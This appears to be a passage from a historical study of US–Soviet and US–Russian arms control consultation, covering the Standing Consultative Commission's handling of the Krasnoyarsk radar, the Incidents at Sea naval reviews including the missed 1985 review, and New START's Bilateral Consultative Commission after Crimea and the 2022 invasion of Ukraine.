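Moscow, in turn, objected that the United States was modernizing its early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. Everard finds the American side as unyielding about this as the Soviet side was about Krasnoyarsk, and the work went ahead. He considers this the commission's clearer failure, because Moscow eventually backed down over Krasnoyarsk.

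Progress on Krasnoyarsk began in July 1988, when the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked the offer to advice Reagan had received from his National Security Planning Group earlier that month. The group had recommended that he formally declare the radar a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to leave the treaty or commit a similar violation.

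The treaty's third review followed in August. In instructions printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, Reagan told the delegates to read out the main statements exactly as Washington had written them and to avoid negotiations and technical discussions. They were to seek the demolition of the radar's two main buildings and the explosive destruction of the foundations, and to reject any trade for Thule and Fylingdales. The conference was to last no more than a week, compared with five weeks in 1982.

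The instructions also said the commission's second session of 1988 was unnecessary because the review would replace it. Washington argued that the parties could agree to drop one of the year's two required sessions. It offered to exchange the required notifications at the review, so that skipping the session would not interrupt them.

The review ended without a settlement. At its start, Karpov had said that the Soviet side was prepared to tear down the radar, or perhaps only its equipment, in exchange for a joint statement, according to Ifft's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1988). American officials wanted the buildings gone as well because the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency all held that workers could quickly reinstall radar equipment in any buildings left standing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact,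 U.S. Says*.

In September the US secretary of state, George Shultz, took up the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz to insist that the Soviets destroy the transmitter and receiver antennas and the buildings that held them. They suggested that the power supply and support buildings might stay, and that a joint statement could express satisfaction with the ABM Treaty. They also suggested that the two ministers agree on the outline and leave the details to experts.

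The Soviet government acknowledged the violation in 1989, six years after the commission first discussed it, and was dismantling the radar when Everard completed his thesis in January 1992. Moscow had made its offer under the threat of a material breach finding, and the ministers worked out the terms themselves. The documents of 1988 therefore do not support Everard's suggestion that the issue "could be said to have been settled within the SCC", with some outside pressure. The commission gave the United States a place to make its case formally but had no means of getting a truthful reply.

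### The special session of July 1986

Moscow had refused a special session in 1983 but asked for one in 1986. That May, Reagan announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the SALT II limits, citing Soviet violations. Both governments had been observing the limits informally, although the treaty had never taken effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Generals Lead Talks on Future of SALT Treaty*, the Soviet government wanted to know whether Washington meant to renounce the treaty formally, and did not want to wait for the regular session in September.

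The Pentagon wanted to refuse to attend because Moscow had turned down the American request three years earlier, but Reagan overruled it. He was under pressure from Congress and other critics at home, and NATO allies disliked the idea that he might abandon the limits while seeking another summit with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The American mission presented the decision to attend as a sign that the United States wanted "truly mutual restraint".

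The delegates met in July for talks that officials expected to last a week at most. General Richard Ellis, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, faced General Vladimir Medvedev of the Soviet General Staff. Both sides imposed a news blackout. The Soviets came to discuss the American decision, and the Americans planned to repeat their full list of Soviet violations. Neither side expected an agreement. The session brought the most important question about SALT II to the body responsible for the treaty, but Reagan had already announced his decision. The United States exceeded the limits that November.

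### Whether the commission was still useful

The presidentially appointed General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament made an influential case against the commission. In a 1983 report on twenty-five years of Soviet conduct, it concluded that "near total reliance on secret diplomacy" had largely failed to restore Soviet compliance. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, Perle said the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, but "the problem is violations". If a government breaks an agreement on purpose, private discussion gives it time to finish what it is building. Hamm, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wanted Washington to publicize the violations and leave the ABM Treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence.

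The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best evidence for this view, because the Soviet delegates gave a false explanation for it and their government kept to that explanation for years. But the commission did not hide the violation. Newspapers reported on the radar within weeks of its discovery, and presidential reports covered it from 1984. Publicity alone did not persuade Moscow to take it down either.

The committee also reopened cases that earlier administrations had considered closed. One was the Soviet Union's late dismantling of old launchers in 1976, which Moscow had admitted unprompted. The committee described the delay as probably a deliberate challenge to American monitoring. A government whose admission is used against it years later has less reason to volunteer another. Everard also questions the committee's independence, because nine of its twelve members were directors of the Committee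 on the Present Danger, a group that had campaigned against SALT II.

Graybeal, the former US commissioner, and Michael Krepon blamed the instructions that governments gave their delegates. In a passage that Everard quotes, they wrote that when agencies within a government disagree, "instructions tend to become increasingly rigid". If the agencies cannot agree on a proposal, the commissioner cannot suggest one and can choose only how to present a fixed position. Graybeal was defending an institution he had helped to run, but Reagan's 1988 instructions, which barred delegates from discussing technical matters, fit his description closely.

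The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether the SS-25 missile complied with SALT II. The treaty allowed each side one new type of long-range missile, and the Soviet Union had already named a different one. It said that the SS-25 was a permitted update of the older SS-13. An update could differ from the original by no more than five percent in size, launch weight and throw-weight, the load that a missile can carry. The Reagan administration estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was about 90 percent greater than the SS-13's. At a press conference in June 1986, a Soviet official replied that the Americans had not counted some of the SS-13's equipment. The Soviet side also objected that the Americans had counted a test package on the SS-25 that the deployed missile would not carry.

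The question was about the weight of particular components, the kind of technical matter the commission existed to discuss. According to Duffy, however, the Americans apparently just accused the Soviets of a violation and told them to end the programme, while the Soviets did not supply the weights that might have supported their case. Shultz conceded on television that a lawyer might find the missile fitted the treaty's wording. Better American instructions would have helped, but the Soviets had to provide the information.

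Other disputes would have been hard to settle even with flexible instructions. SALT II barred each side from encrypting its missile test signals when this prevented the other from checking compliance. When the Americans complained, the Soviets asked which signals the Americans needed. A precise answer would have revealed what American intelligence could intercept and helped the Soviets hide it.

The commission's delegates signed nothing in Reagan's first term, but in June 1985 they completed a common understanding addressing a long-standing US suspicion that the Soviet Union was using air defence radars in missile defence tests. It reportedly banned the use of such radars during these tests unless a hostile aircraft was nearby. In December 1986 *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, charged that SALT's opponents in the administration had "essentially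 destroyed" the commission. That was an overstatement, since the commission had reached the radar agreement only the year before and was still holding sessions in 1988.

In his report to Congress that December, Reagan did not mention the understanding and said that the Soviet Union had probably violated the ABM Treaty in this area. The Arms Control Association called this a prime example of the administration making public charges about matters that the commission could resolve or already had. The 1988 instructions contain a partial answer to this criticism. The understanding applied only while missiles were in flight, and the administration was also worried about radars operating together at other times.

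## US–Soviet naval talks under the Incidents at Sea Agreement

While the Standing Consultative Commission argued about radars and missiles, American and Soviet naval officers held annual meetings to review complaints about ships and aircraft that came dangerously close to each other. The long run of these meetings is the main evidence for the idea that talks between armed services outlast talks between diplomats. But the navies missed a review in 1985 because of a killing on land.

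### What the agreement requires

In the 1960s Soviet crews harassed American carriers by aiming weapons, firing flares, shining searchlights and manoeuvring dangerously close to them. Soviet officials complained about low-flying American jets. In a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), the historian David Winkler recounts how the USS Walker collided with Soviet destroyers on two successive days in May 1967. Gerald Ford, then House Republican leader, wanted Washington to consider letting the Navy fire in such cases. The Johnson administration proposed talks instead, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions. The two sides signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

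The agreement applies on and above the high seas. Ships must keep far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and a ship watching another must not endanger it. Crews may not point guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship to simulate an attack, launch objects towards it or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects that could endanger them. Crews must use the standard international flag, light and sound signals, for example to show that a ship is about to launch aircraft or that submarines are exercising below.

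Each navy should normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navies send complaints about incidents through their naval attachés in each other's capitals. They also review the agreement every year, taking turns as host. The first review, in May 1973, produced a protocol that banned simulated attacks on merchant ships and other nonmilitary vessels. Many other governments copied the agreement, and the United States and China signed a maritime agreement with similar aims in 1998.

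The two sides never agreed on whether to set fixed minimum distances between ships. Soviet negotiators wanted them, but the Americans refused because such limits would have hindered their intelligence gathering and might have set a precedent for talks on the law of the sea. Soviet delegates raised the proposal again at later reviews without success, but they continued to attend.

### The reviews after Afghanistan

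*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how American officials came close to postponing the 1980 review, which was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. That spring the USS Harlan County, a landing ship, was observing Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed that month.

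Pentagon officials had already considered postponing the meeting because of Afghanistan, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, later considered a delay too, and a vice admiral asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, opposed this. He argued that Moscow could call the delay a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement, and that the review meeting was the place to seek redress for violations. Cifrino prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow in May.

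The Americans showed their disapproval of the invasion of Afghanistan by declining the usual lavish entertainment outside Moscow. Their Soviet hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded the country.

In April 1981 the State Department told the White House that the two navies had held their review every year, whatever the state of relations. Its memo, in the Reagan Library's *Navy* folder, recommended inviting the Soviets to Washington under the previous year's restrictions, with five days of talks instead of ten and no goodwill tour. Dennis Blair, who had attended one of the sessions, urged the White House to go ahead. He thought the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". Richard Allen, the national security adviser, agreed to the review a month after recommending a delay to the Standing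 Consultative Commission's session. That session raised the awkward question of whether to keep observing the SALT limits, whereas the State Department and the Pentagon both supported the naval agreement.

The entertainment stayed modest. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in suburban Virginia. In 1982 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, barred the American delegation from overnight trips outside Moscow. Winkler nevertheless describes the talks of 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

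The talks also settled complaints more directly than the Standing Consultative Commission usually did. Three weeks after the 1983 review, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans had raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the United States had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

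After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet Navy interfered with American and Japanese recovery operations. In *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016), the commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalls that Washington protested under the agreement and the harassment ended. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegates at the 1984 review conciliatory and open about what their ships had done. Both men were recalling an episode in which their own navy got its way, and Winkler includes no Soviet account for comparison.

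### The missed review of 1985

On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army liaison officer. Washington called the shooting unprovoked. Moscow said Nicholson had been illegally photographing a military installation and was running away, according to NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks*. About a week later Shultz and Dobrynin agreed that the two armies' commanders in Europe would meet to prevent further incidents. Senior officers met on 12 April, reportedly to discuss the killing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). The two governments therefore already had a military forum for the dispute when it reached the naval talks.

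Weinberger wanted to protest more widely. He asked Reagan to stop the commerce secretary from travelling to Moscow and gave Nicholson's death as one of three reasons, according to a newspaper article that the CIA filed as *New York Times Report on Cabinet Discussion of the JCC Trip*. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* reported that he also ordered the naval review, due in Washington that spring, to be strictly business. He did so over the Navy's protests and without consulting Shultz or Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, according to the editorial.

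The Soviet side called off the review. A State Department spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea* said the Soviets had decided not to come "at this time". They gave no formal explanation, but American officials said the decision followed a Pentagon announcement that it would curtail or drop the social and informal sessions because Moscow had neither apologized for Nicholson's death nor compensated his family. The navies had always held the annual meeting on schedule before. The spokesman said both sides still considered the talks important and would try to find another date.

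Soviet officers had accepted reduced hospitality since 1980, so the loss of a few dinners does not fully explain why the Soviets stayed away. The new restrictions seem to have been stricter than the old ones, which had allowed some sightseeing. The new restrictions also penalized Soviet naval officers for a Soviet Army sentry's actions. It is unclear whether the Soviet Navy chose to stay away or political leaders decided for it.

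The date of the next meeting is also uncertain. Winkler wrote in a 1996 paper that the agreement survived the invasion of Afghanistan and the loss of the airliner, but he did not mention the break in 1985. A photograph caption in his 2016 article describes a gathering at the Naval Observatory, apparently the one in 2012, as the fortieth annual review. The first review took place in 1973, so that number would fit if the 1985 review was held late that year rather than skipped. But the caption writer may have been counting anniversaries of the agreement. The agreement stayed in force in the meantime, and attachés could exchange complaints without waiting for the annual meeting.

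Weinberger's gesture brought no quick apology. In June 1988, more than three years after the killing, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, expressed regret for it. By then Reagan, Weinberger and Weinberger's successor had repeatedly raised the matter in meetings with Soviet leaders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985*.

In early 1986 American officials were still boycotting receptions for Soviet Armed Forces Day. In *Letter From Secretary of State Shultz to the President's Assistant*, Shultz accepted the boycott but wanted to separate such "highly visible events" from working contacts with Soviet officers. He pointed out that Reagan had publicly endorsed more military exchanges in May 1985, shortly before the naval talks fell through. This distinction is sensible, but it might not have saved the naval review, because the Soviets stayed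 away even though Weinberger had kept the working sessions and removed only the hospitality.

### Why the talks lasted as long as they did

The navies held twelve reviews in twelve years before the break. Winkler thought the annual meeting and the use of naval attachés instead of foreign ministry staff were essential to the agreement's durability, according to the Nepali news site Khabarhub's review of his later book. Other common explanations are the officers' professional respect for each other, the lack of publicity and the danger that both navies faced every day.

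The American and Soviet naval officers respected each other. Before the 1973 review, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. When the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel told its leader, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. But naval officers did not always protect the talks. In 1980 the US Navy's leaders were ready to postpone the meeting, and a legal adviser's argument kept it on schedule. In 1985 the Navy did defend its review, but Weinberger ignored the Navy.

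Leaving diplomats out of the lead also had a drawback in 1985, because it let the defence secretary change the terms of the meeting without asking the secretary of state, who favoured military contacts. Several agencies had a say in the Standing Consultative Commission's instructions, which often made its delegates rigid but also made it harder for one official to disrupt a session. The commission completed its understanding on air defence radars in June 1985, the month newspapers reported the collapse of the naval review. A year later the Pentagon tried to keep the United States away from a special session of the commission, but Reagan overruled it. The mid-1980s therefore provide evidence against the claim that talks between armed services are safer than talks led by diplomats.

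Low publicity is a weaker explanation. Smith says the negotiations of 1971 and 1972 went quickly partly because the naval staffs kept them from attracting political attention. But the two governments signed the agreement at a summit, and Lehman praised the reviews at a news conference. In 1981 the National Security Council staff listed "some form of public contact with the Soviets" among the reasons to hold the talks.

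The danger at sea better explains why both sides wanted the talks. Winkler's book lists some 250 hostile encounters, according to Bogart in *Incidents at Sea*. In 1971 a Soviet officer also told an American negotiator that the Soviet navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships, and that some might lack the maturity and skill to handle them safely. Because both sides faced this danger, a spate of incidents could be a reason to meet, as Cifrino argued in 1980. The danger did not prevent the cancellation of talks in 1985, but it may be why both governments immediately said they wanted a new date.

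The Soviet Navy's wish for recognition could explain both why the talks lasted so long and why they were interrupted. Winkler describes the navy as the junior service in the Soviet military, and the talks made it the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the US delegation, thought that Soviet officers saw the agreement as setting their service apart. If the navy came partly for recognition, it had good reason to be conciliatory in 1984, when the agreement seemed at risk, and to stay away in 1985, when its hosts withdrew the usual courtesies. However, most of the evidence for this motive comes from Americans, who may have underestimated how much the Soviets cared about safety.

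### Reviews since 2014

It is unclear whether the two navies held reviews in 2014 and 2015, after Russia seized Crimea. They did meet in June 2016, after a Russian fighter had barrel-rolled over an American reconnaissance plane that spring and other Russian aircraft had flown very close to a US destroyer. The head of the US Navy, Admiral John Richardson, told Stars and Stripes (2016) that the Americans had used the review to tell the Russians that such behaviour was "just not helpful". The newspaper's late-July report also mentioned two close encounters with American warships in the Mediterranean during the previous month, so the review had not ended such incidents. The report placed the meeting in Naples, but the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* says that the Russian Navy hosted it in Moscow on 8 June.

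The navies met again at Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, according to the U.S. Navy, and in Washington in July 2019. They did not meet in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records the next review, on 25 May 2021. The pandemic, rather than any political protest, caused this 22-month gap between meetings.

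It is unclear whether the navies have held a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That May, Winkler wrote that the agreement's fiftieth anniversary would pass without the vodka toasts of the fortieth. He thought the war could justify withdrawing from the incidents-at-sea agreements between Russia and Western countries, but he favoured keeping them because their negotiators had intended them for such times. He did not say whether that year's review would go ahead.

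## New START's commission after Crimea and after the full invasion of Ukraine

The United States and Russia set up the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) under the New START treaty of 2010. Its delegates kept to their schedule of two sessions a year after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but they never met again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The treaty and its rules on meetings were nearly identical in both crises, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference.

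### What the treaty required

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. To check these numbers, each country could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two also exchanged databases every March and September, and notified each other when a missile, launcher or bomber changed location or status. The notifications passed through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that handle arms control messages. The centers exchanged over 2,300 notifications in little more than the treaty's first year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

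Article XII of New START created the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), and Part Six of the treaty's protocol set out how it worked. *New START ABA*, the State Department's article-by-article analysis, describes it as closely modelled on the commission of the 1991 START treaty, the body that had worked out how Russia should mark its RS-24 missiles. The delegates could resolve compliance questions, consider whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon, and discuss other issues that either side raised. They could also change the protocol if this did not affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. Larger changes needed a treaty amendment and US Senate consent, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010).

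On paper, the meeting clause was hard to evade. The parties had to hold at least two sessions a year "unless otherwise agreed", and one whenever either side asked. Either side could put any question within the commission's remit on the agenda. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, a session had to take place within 45 days of the requested date. A government that stalled by turning down dates, as either side could in the Standing Consultative Commission, would eventually violate the treaty, although the other side could do little except complain or retaliate.

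Without these sessions, the two countries could not exchange telemetry under the treaty. Telemetry is the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, and the delegates had to agree each year on the number of launches for which they would share it. According to the commission's published decisions, they agreed on one launch per country every year from 2012 to 2019.

### What survived the annexation of Crimea

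Armed men seized Crimea's parliament on 27 February 2014. The next day, in Geneva, the American and Russian commissioners signed an agreement on how to measure the cover over a Trident II missile's warheads during an inspection. Their session had probably opened before the crisis, so the agreement is weak evidence that the commission could keep working during one.

The treaty came under more direct pressure on 8 March, when a source in the Russian defence ministry told the state news agency TASS that Russia was ready to stop receiving New START inspectors because the Pentagon had suspended military cooperation. The source said that American and NATO threats over Ukraine allowed Russia to declare force majeure. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the protocol allowed a party to cancel an inspection only for force majeure, which the association read as meaning natural events, not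 human behaviour.

Moscow dropped the idea within days. On 12 March Anatoly Antonov, a deputy defence minister, said Russia would continue to meet its obligations. Two days later a senior foreign ministry official told the Arms Control Association that inspections were continuing in a "regular and unhindered way". Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, repeated the assurance that spring, although both countries were by then pulling out of other forums, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says START Deal With U.S. Still On Despite Ukraine Crisis* (2014). In June he promised inspections "in full format", according to Interfax's *Russia not planning to suspend START inspections*.

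The United States and Russia continued New START inspections after Russia annexed Crimea. Each country had carried out 56 inspections by 14 March 2014, for a total of 112. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI put the total at 328 by the end of 2021, although the pandemic had stopped inspections in March 2020. The two countries therefore carried out 216 inspections in the six years after the annexation, an average of 36 a year, the most the treaty allowed. They had also exchanged more than 6,000 notifications since the treaty took effect, according to a US State Department speech in 2014, and over 23,100 by the end of 2021, according to SIPRI.

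The commission's sessions were just as regular. The fifth took place in February 2013, according to the State Department's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013), and the eighteenth in November 2019, according to TASS (2019). That makes fourteen sessions in seven years, or two a year. By this count, thirteen sessions took place from 2014 through 2021, and only the first opened before the seizure of Crimea.

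The annual telemetry decision moved from February in 2015 to April in 2016 because the delegates had agreed in October 2015 to extend the deadline for discussing telemetry from 65 days after the new year to 120.

Much of the work was detailed. The delegates signed eight agreements between 2012 and 2017, starting with *Agreement Number 1* (2012) on equipment for playing back telemetry. The seventh, signed in April 2017, required any radiation detector that could measure more than neutrons to leave the inspected country, and allowed either side to seal inspectors' detector cases. That October the delegates rescheduled a data exchange so that the databases would cover the period up to 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect.

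The commission also dealt with a compliance dispute. The United States had converted some of its launchers so that they no longer counted under the treaty, and Russia complained that it could not verify that the conversions were irreversible. The United States replied that the treaty did not require them to be. Russia also wrote to the US Congress about the dispute, a step that FAS called unprecedented. Delegates to the commission were still discussing the matter in 2019 and had not settled it. Even so, the commission did more than its INF Treaty counterpart, which the two governments had bypassed for years.

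In 2014, the United States and Russia were still reducing their forces to meet the treaty's 2018 limits, which gave each a reason to keep watching the other. This may be why neither stopped the inspections that year.

### The pandemic pause

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to halt inspections because of COVID-19, at first until 1 May, and to postpone the BCC session due in March, according to Ednews' *Russia, US halt inspections under New START due to coronavirus outbreak*. The words "unless otherwise agreed" in the meeting clause allowed them to skip sessions in this way.

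The delegates next met in Geneva from 5 to 14 October 2021, almost 23 months after their previous session. The two sides kept exchanging notifications in the meantime. In 2020, FAS's *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* put the total so far at 19,852, and the two sides sent over 3,000 more before the end of 2021. They also extended the treaty for five years in February 2021.

Inspections did not resume, however. That December, two months before the invasion, Ryabkov said they would resume "as the sanitary situation improves", Bugos of the Arms Control Association reported. He was still treating public health as the only obstacle.

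### Flights, visas and Geneva

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Washington paused the strategic stability dialogue, in which the two governments had been discussing what might follow New START. Work under the treaty itself continued for a while. On 8 March Alexander Darchiyev, a Russian foreign ministry official, said that Moscow was preparing for the commission's spring session, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. The two governments also exchanged their spring data, although Vladimir Putin had put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert on 27 February.

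The commission did not hold its spring session. The dispute became public that summer, when the United States tried to restart inspections and Russia barred American inspectors on 8 August. Ryabkov said that an American notice of an inspection in the coming days had prompted the decision, according to DW's *New START* (2022). Russia argued that visa restrictions and Western limits on Russian flights kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases, which gave the United States an unfair advantage.

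If Western flight bans kept Russian inspectors from travelling, as Moscow claimed, the bar on inspections began partly as a side effect of sanctions meant to punish the invasion, not to obstruct the treaty. An inspection team also needs an aircraft, a crew and a route through other countries' airspace, so Washington could not remove every obstacle alone. But the State Department spokesman, Ned Price, said that American sanctions were "fully compatible" with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspections, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. Pifer (2023) argues in *How the war in Ukraine hinders US-Russian nuclear arms control* that American officials could have resolved the visa and travel problems.

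Russia could easily have tested Price's assurance by announcing an inspection and seeing whether its team got through, but it never did. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) dates the last Russian notice of an inspection to 25 February 2020, before the pandemic pause. In the same fact sheet, Washington announced that it was revoking visas already issued to Russian inspectors and aircrew, along with standing clearances for their aircraft. At least some Russians therefore held the necessary US papers as late as June 2023. This weakens the complaint about visas but does not resolve the problem of allied airspace.

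New START's commission normally met in Geneva, but Russia no longer regarded Switzerland as neutral after the Swiss joined the sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *Russia, US Put Off First Arms-Treaty Talks Since Ukraine War* (2022). In early November 2022, less than a year after the full invasion, Russia and the United States agreed to meet in Cairo instead.

### The session that Russia called off

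The Cairo session was scheduled for 29 November to 6 December 2022 and would have been the first in more than a year, and the first since the invasion. Price had announced on 8 November that the delegates would discuss inspections, not Ukraine. Two weeks before the session, the heads of the CIA and Russian foreign intelligence met in Ankara, where the American side repeated its warnings against using nuclear weapons.

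Moscow called off the session on 28 November, the day before it was due to open. By then the American delegation had arrived in Egypt, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *New START Letter 2023* (2023). Lee (2022) reported in *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks* that Russia promised to propose new dates but gave no reason. A White House spokesman said officials would try to find out through the embassy what had happened.

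Ryabkov told reporters the next day that the decision had been made "at the political level", according to the Associated Press' *Russia says nuclear talks with U.S. delayed amid differences, tension over Ukraine* (2022). He complained that the Americans wanted to discuss only inspections and had refused to take up Russian concerns about how the two sides counted weapons. He added that events in Ukraine had naturally played a part, because arms control could not be "immune" to them. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022) reports that he also insisted the meeting had been postponed, not cancelled.

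The Cairo session was never rescheduled. In early 2023 the Arms Control Association reported that Moscow was refusing to set new dates because of American rhetoric and actions related to the war. On 31 January the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia as complying with the treaty. It treated the missed session and the refusal of inspections as separate violations. American critics of the treaty had already used the postponement to argue against it. The House committee's letter called the 2021 extension a gift to Putin and warned that ignoring Russian non-compliance would damage American credibility.

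### Ukraine, travel or the treaty itself

Travel difficulties do not explain why the Russians stayed away from Cairo. Their delegates could reach Egypt without an American visa or American airspace, and their government had accepted the venue only weeks earlier.

Ryabkov's complaint about counting weapons was probably about the converted American launchers, a dispute that predated the full-scale war and clearly fell within the commission's remit. If the United States really did refuse to discuss anything but inspections, Russia had a fair grievance. But Part Six entitled Russia to put the matter on the agenda even if the United States objected. The Russian delegates might not have got a useful answer in Cairo, but they had no chance of getting one there because they did not go.

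Officials in Moscow increasingly cited the war itself. A few days after Ryabkov spoke, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said it was impossible to discuss strategic stability "while ignoring everything that is happening in Ukraine", which Pifer took as confirmation of the real motive. In January 2023 Ryabkov said that New START "may well fall victim" to the dispute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia blocks US arms control inspectors in blow to milestone treaty*. Most likely, Moscow had a genuine treaty complaint and some genuine travel problems, but halted the commission to protest American support for Ukraine. Russia thus linked the commission to a war it had started, while the United States wanted to meet despite protesting the invasion.

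Pifer notes that American officials had also used linkage, by making the wider strategic stability talks conditional on New START returning to normal. They meant this as an incentive, but it let Moscow block both with a single refusal. The Americans wanted the wider talks at the time to discuss Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and plan for the treaty's expiry.

Several things had changed since 2014. By late 2022 the United States was sending Ukraine weapons on a large scale for use against Russian troops, so Moscow had much more reason to protest. Both countries had also reached the treaty's limits years before. By August 2022 the pandemic had halted inspections for more than two years, so Russia only had to decline to resume them. In March 2014 it would have had to turn away inspectors who were arriving regularly, on a legal pretext that did not fit.

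### Suspension and countermeasures

Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the treaty, and Moscow formally notified Washington a week later. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin said Russia would not resume implementation unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks. The delegates to the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) could have done nothing about either demand.

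On the day of the formal notice, Russia also stopped sending the treaty's notifications, which did not require a meeting and had continued through the pandemic, the invasion and the Cairo cancellation. In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the commission. Russia promptly rejected the proposal, citing the suspension, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). On 14 March the United States told Russia that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by all its obligations.

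The United States then stopped some of the same activities, in four steps that it called lawful countermeasures. It withheld the database due on 30 March after confirming that Russia would not send its own. From 1 June it also withheld the treaty's notifications, barred Russian inspectors and declined to provide telemetry. Withholding telemetry changed nothing, because the treaty required it only for a number of launches agreed on by the delegates, who were no longer meeting.

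Washington called the measures proportionate and reversible, and said international law allowed them as a way to induce Russia to comply again. Russia did not return to compliance, and an American official said on 2 June that it had refused to change course when the two governments spoke the week before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. The measures did spare Washington from sending Moscow detailed data and getting none back. Washington still published its totals for deployed weapons in May 2023, but these were a small part of the data it was withholding from Moscow.

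The consequences of losing the commission became clearer in 2024. In its 2025 report, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads when it last reported its numbers, and the Department wrote that Russia "may have exceeded" that limit by a small number at times. The Department called this a serious compliance concern but did not judge that Russian non-compliance threatened American national security.

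A small excess of warheads is hard to confirm or rule out from satellite images, because one missile can carry several. Under the treaty, Russia would have declared the number of warheads on each missile at an inspected base, and American inspectors would have picked one missile and counted its warheads. Delegates could have discussed any discrepancy at the commission's next session. Instead, the United States raised its concern through other contacts. As late as December 2024, Russia replied that it intended to stay within the limits, but it declined to discuss the matter or provide information. The State Department conceded that even full inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

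### What outlived the commission

Some notifications continued because separate agreements required them. A 1988 agreement requires each government to notify the other before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, and a 1989 agreement requires notice of major strategic exercises. The United States kept sending both kinds when it stopped the New START notifications in June 2023. Russia had said when it suspended the treaty that it would keep sending launch notifications and observing the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

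These messages could keep a missile test from being mistaken for an attack. In April 2023 Russia tested an intercontinental missile from Kapustin Yar, and about a week later the United States tested a Minuteman III from California, according to the Arms Control Association. A government that detects an unannounced launch has minutes to decide whether it is under attack, so announcing a test protects the country conducting it as much as the country watching.

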